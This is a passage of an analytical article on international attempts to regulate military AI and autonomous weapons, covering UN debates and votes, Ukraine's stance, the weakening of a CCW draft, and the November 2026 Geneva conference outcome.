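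Kratsios repeated the position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed his speech to the Council as firm notice that the UN would not dictate American policy. Axios (2025) cautioned that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to deal with it.

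Kratsios's argument is a weak objection to rules on weapons. A ban on weapons that choose human targets on their own would not slow the use of AI in medicine or business, and a treaty is hardly centralized control, since it binds only the states that join it. Klare took Kratsios to be ruling out any international oversight of military AI. The words Klare quoted are less clear. They reject control by international bodies, but not necessarily every agreement between governments. Still, a government that speaks so broadly against global rules is unlikely to lead the effort to write them.

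Russia objected that work in the Security Council would duplicate work elsewhere, including that of the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The concern about overlap is fair, and France, which supports Council debates on AI, also wanted them coordinated with other efforts. But the Geneva group decides by consensus, so Russia can block an agreement there just as it can veto a resolution in the Council. China committed itself to very little, calling for a "people-centered approach" with accountability and a basis in international law.

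Other states were more supportive of regulation. Klare reported that many speakers, including Lee and Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called for formal measures to control the military use of AI. Lammy's call was the closest thing to European support for Zelensky's demand that day, though he made it in a separate debate.

Turkey, a major exporter of drones, partly defended military AI when the debate resumed on 26 September. Its deputy foreign minister called the growing military use of AI "inevitable", according to a United Nations transcript, and said that responsible use could make attacks more accurate and help protect civilians. He also warned of mistakes and misuse, and wanted states to keep people suitably involved and work out an approach together. But accuracy also helps an army that is trying to hit civilians, as piloted drone attacks on people in Kherson had already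 shown.

Yejin Choi, a Stanford University computer scientist who briefed the Council, shared Zelensky's unease about "the few who control AI systems", but for a different reason. She said a handful of companies and countries dominated AI, and she wanted smaller, more adaptable models that more people could build and use. That is an attractive remedy for schools and hospitals, but for weapons it would make Zelensky's other fear worse, because small, cheap models are just what a cartel or terrorist group would need to guide a drone. Neither Choi nor Zelensky addressed the conflict between giving more people control of AI and limiting who can use it in weapons.

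The debate also covered disinformation, cyberattacks, health systems and peacekeeping. Algeria warned against treating Africa as a "lab rat" for new technology. Slovenia suggested regular briefings for the Council, a modest proposal that its members could have carried out. On 25 September the General Assembly held the first meeting of its new global dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue was open to every member state but, Klare noted, did not consider military uses of AI, the subject on which Zelensky had demanded rules.

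### Commentators

Mark Lacy, a senior lecturer in global affairs at Lancaster University, responded to the speech in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. His article was titled *Zelensky says a destructive drone arms race looms, but dystopia isn't inevitable*. He wrote that AI could soon make swarms of coordinated drones possible, and that the first signs of what had been science fiction were now appearing, including in the Ukrainian military.

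Zelensky had not mentioned swarms, but they strengthen his case. A single autonomous drone replaces one pilot, whereas a swarm could let one person direct an attack that would otherwise take dozens. "Beginnings" also accurately described the technology in 2025, when Ukraine had only carried out small experiments. Zelensky did not think dystopia was inevitable either. He said that the world had "a real chance" of avoiding catastrophe, but only if it forced Russia to stop. An optimist would differ from him mainly on whether anything less would be enough, such as better defences against drones or rules that states adopt while the war goes on.

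About a week after the speech, the League of Ukrainian Canadians, a diaspora organisation, published *The Frankenstein War*, which said the warning "must be heeded". It also praised Ukrainians for having "reinvented war technologically" with software, robots and drones. Like Zelensky, it treated these weapons as both a national achievement and a danger to the world. Both can be true, but heeding the warning would at some point mean accepting limits on the weapons, and praising them makes that harder.

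The most serious argument against asking for rules at all came before the speech, in a June 2025 article on AI drones in Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025), a Russian newspaper in exile. The article argued that a meaningful treaty was unlikely in the political climate of the time, so countries should prepare for a world with such weapons. It noted that powerful AI chips could cost up to $50,000 each, far too much for most drones, but predicted that demand for AI in phones would bring the price down. That forecast has held up well, as the computers in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia 13 months after the article cost a few hundred dollars.

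The article contrasted this view with that of Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long campaigned for a treaty to stop the spread of small, mass-produced drones controlled by AI. He also backed *Slaughterbots*, a short film that dramatises the danger. Governments can prepare for such weapons and negotiate about them at the same time. The treaty Russell wants would not have to stop every workshop, because a terrorist with ten home-made drones is much less dangerous than one who can buy 10,000 from a factory. Even that would be difficult, because Ukraine and Russia already have the factories, and making a piloted drone autonomous increasingly requires only a cheap computer and some software.

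China might have more influence than either of them. According to the same article, it dominates the supply chain for drone weapons except for the AI processors. A treaty that included China could therefore restrict most of the parts even if Russia stayed out, although many of the same parts go into phones and civilian drones.

Another objection is that rules would bind Ukraine but not Russia. Zelensky had acted on this reasoning himself in June 2025, three months before the speech, when he signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. A treaty on AI weapons could address the objection by releasing states from its rules when fighting an enemy that broke them. Many states joined the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons on that understanding. Ukraine could safely accept such a rule, but if Russia ignored it, the rule would not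 restrain either army in the war that had prompted Zelensky to ask for one.

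## What became of the demand for global rules

### Where states can make rules

Zelensky named no forum for the rules he wanted, but governments already had two. In the General Assembly, all 193 UN members can vote and a majority can pass a resolution, but resolutions on weapons are not legally binding. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can adopt protocols, which become law for the states that accept them. They adopted one in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol, or even the talks that might lead to one.

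States can avoid that veto by writing a treaty elsewhere, as many did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly also convened the negotiations that produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons. By October 2025, 74 states had joined, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, but none of them has nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could probably attract most governments, but not most of the leading manufacturers.

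### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Zelensky said that setting rules for AI weapons was as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not say the same methods would work for both. Still, the nuclear control system is the obvious model for anyone who uses his comparison.

The control of nuclear weapons rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that promise mainly by tracking material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, which is expensive and hard to hide. Governments declare how much material they hold and where. Inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements, seal containers,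 install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. They aim to notice in time if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

Rules on AI weapons would be hard to verify because inspectors would have no scarce material like plutonium to track. The only difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be software, which an army could install the day after an inspection. Anyone with the software can copy it and send it across a border in seconds. Counting the hardware would not help much, because there are millions of drones and their computers can be ordinary commercial products. Armies would also have a good reason to keep inspectors out, since anyone who can read a drone's targeting software may learn how to fool it.

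Some checks are still possible. Investigators can sometimes tell from wreckage what a drone was looking for, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could also require armies to record what a drone's operator saw and approved. But these checks work after an attack, whereas nuclear inspectors try to catch a state before it has a bomb.

The nuclear system has large gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, partly because they are hard to make. Drones are easier to make, so rules on AI in weapons would have to concentrate on how armies use these weapons, because controlling who has them is probably impossible.

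### How Ukraine voted

Ukraine's UN votes are the best test of whether its policy followed the speech. On 2 December 2024, nine months before the speech, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Ukraine abstained, as did Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states. Many of the abstaining states had invested heavily in military AI to develop autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024).

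The next resolution on the subject came before the Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November 2025, six weeks after the speech. It asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument that their experts were drafting, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called this "a modest approach" in its statement *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Austria and 30 other states, including Ukraine's neighbour Moldova, sponsored the text, but Ukraine did not.

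Ukraine did not vote on it in the committee either. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records 156 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, and Ukraine is in none of these groups. Its delegates were present that day and voted for another resolution, on AI in the military domain, which Ukraine had co-sponsored, and for all 14 of the paragraphs on which the committee voted separately.

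The full Assembly adopted both texts on 1 December 2025. Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions, and the resolution on military AI passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations account of the meeting does not list Ukraine among the states that voted against or abstained on either text. Ukraine co-sponsored the resolution on military AI, so it almost certainly voted for it. On autonomous weapons, it either voted yes, which would be a shift from its position in 2024, or again did not vote.

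Ukraine did not give its own explanation of vote in the committee, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Britain explained its vote on behalf of a group of states not named in the list. Two weeks earlier, in a statement on conventional weapons to the committee, the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) had supported the CCW, endorsed a separate European Union statement, and condemned Russia's use of cluster munitions and Iran's supply of drones to Russia. The delegation did not mention autonomous weapons or AI, although Zelensky had warned the Assembly about them a month before.

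The most likely explanation is that Ukraine did not want to commit itself against weapons it might need. Fear of Russia alone cannot explain its caution, because Romania and the Baltic states, which had also abstained in 2024, voted yes in the committee in 2025. Those countries were not at war, but the resolution would not have made Ukraine's army give up any drones, so supporting it would have done Ukraine little harm.

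The resolution that Ukraine did sponsor is closer to Zelensky's demand, which covered more than autonomous weapons. But it only arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva.

### Why Russia and the United States voted no

The United States voted for resolutions on both subjects in 2024 and against both in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the U.S. delegation objected to the text on military AI because it might lead to centralized control of the technology, the same concern Kratsios had raised in the Security Council. Three days of informal talks fall far short of such control, but the United States worried that they might lead to it.

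Russia has voted against every Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons since the first, in 2023. It said then that the text was meant to undermine what states had created under the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). It repeated the complaint a year later in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). The objection had some basis in 2024, when the Assembly set up consultations outside the CCW, which 96 states attended the following May. It made much less sense in 2025, because the new resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete the work and ordered no further consultations.

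The Assembly also adopted a resolution demanding human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Four nuclear powers, Russia, the United States, Britain and France, voted against it, although Britain and France had supported the other two texts in the committee.

### What the experts' draft lost

The CCW's expert group held its last session before the November conference from 31 August to 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours weakening the draft agreement, according to a Washington Post report summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). They removed requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", that users take ethics into account, and that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The session was held behind closed doors with the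 cameras off, and the Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The consensus rule probably mattered more, because it let either country reject the whole draft, so the others had to choose between a weaker text and none.

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said the changes could mean that machines "make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". Neither government answered the Post's questions about them. In a preview of the November conference, AFP reported that the United States wanted appropriate human supervision when forces use such weapons, while France wanted people to stay involved in the decision itself. One practical argument for the looser standard is that a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, too little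 time for a person to check each target. But the negotiators could have made an exception for such defences and kept the check for everything else.

The United States also had a more immediate reason to dislike the check. NV, citing the Post, reports that American forces used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Teams of officers could verify targets at that speed, but a duty to do it carefully would slow the attack. The draft was not binding, so the deletions changed no law, but any treaty negotiations would have started from that text.

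### Zelensky's speech of September 2026

Zelensky returned to the General Assembly on 23 September 2026. *Zelenskyy urges world leaders to cut off Russia's money and war machine* (Bellini, 2026) reports that Russian drones struck Kyiv the same day. Zelensky said the war had to end before AI began to direct the fighting on its own. He thought this could happen as soon as the following year, according to RBC-Ukraine and the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA.

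This went further than his 2025 warning about drones that attack by themselves. A few such drones were probably in use by the time he spoke again. Software that runs a battle would have to decide where to attack, with what and when, which is much harder than recognising a propane tank. The forecast of 2027 therefore looks early, unless he meant that AI would take over only some of these decisions.

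These reports describe peace with Russia, rather than rules for AI, as the remedy. The short summary in the President of Ukraine's *Putin Is “Patient Zero”* (2026) likewise calls on the world to stop Russia's leader, take away Russia's ability to wage war and force it to de-escalate, and does not mention AI. His office's summary a year earlier had included the call for AI rules.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

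On 16 November 2026, weeks before Guterres's deadline, the CCW's parties met for the review conference they hold about every five years. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the conference launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines that no human controls.

Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. That majority would easily carry a resolution in the General Assembly, but in Geneva a single objection could block the instrument.

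The talks overran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, before the parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, in the words of the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni. Thoni said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Negotiating usually implies working towards a treaty. An "instrument" can be a binding protocol or a non-binding declaration, and the parties did not settle which.

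ABC News reported that advocacy groups blamed Russia most for the obstruction, and that Russia, like the United States, wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. In September Russia had defended each state's right to choose its own methods of control. That position has some logic, because an army that accepted strict limits could not easily tell whether its enemy was keeping to them. But letting every state set its own limits does not solve that problem, and an agreed standard would at least give investigators something to measure an attack against.

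Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that people could focus on its shortcomings. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that states had agreed only to talk for a 14th year.

Tegmark is right about the pace but a little unfair about the content. The expert group's previous task was to put together elements that an instrument might contain, and the parties have now agreed to work on the instrument itself. This is progress, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

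Even if negotiations succeed, the rules would come late by Zelensky's standard. The ban on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force after states adopted it. If the CCW's parties adopted a binding protocol in late 2028 and it took as long, it would enter into force in the second half of 2031, about six years after his warning.

A protocol on autonomous weapons would cover only part of what Zelensky asked for. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was very narrow and left out much of the use of AI on the battlefield. The protocol might not apply to a chatbot that proposes targets to officers, or to the terminal guidance that Ukraine and Russia already use.

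Ukraine was not one of the seven states that proposed negotiations. Russia led the resistance, which gave Ukraine an obvious opportunity to champion the rules its president had called for. The ABC News and New Indian Express reports on the outcome, which come from the Associated Press and AFP, do not mention Ukraine's position or any effort by its delegates to promote the rules.
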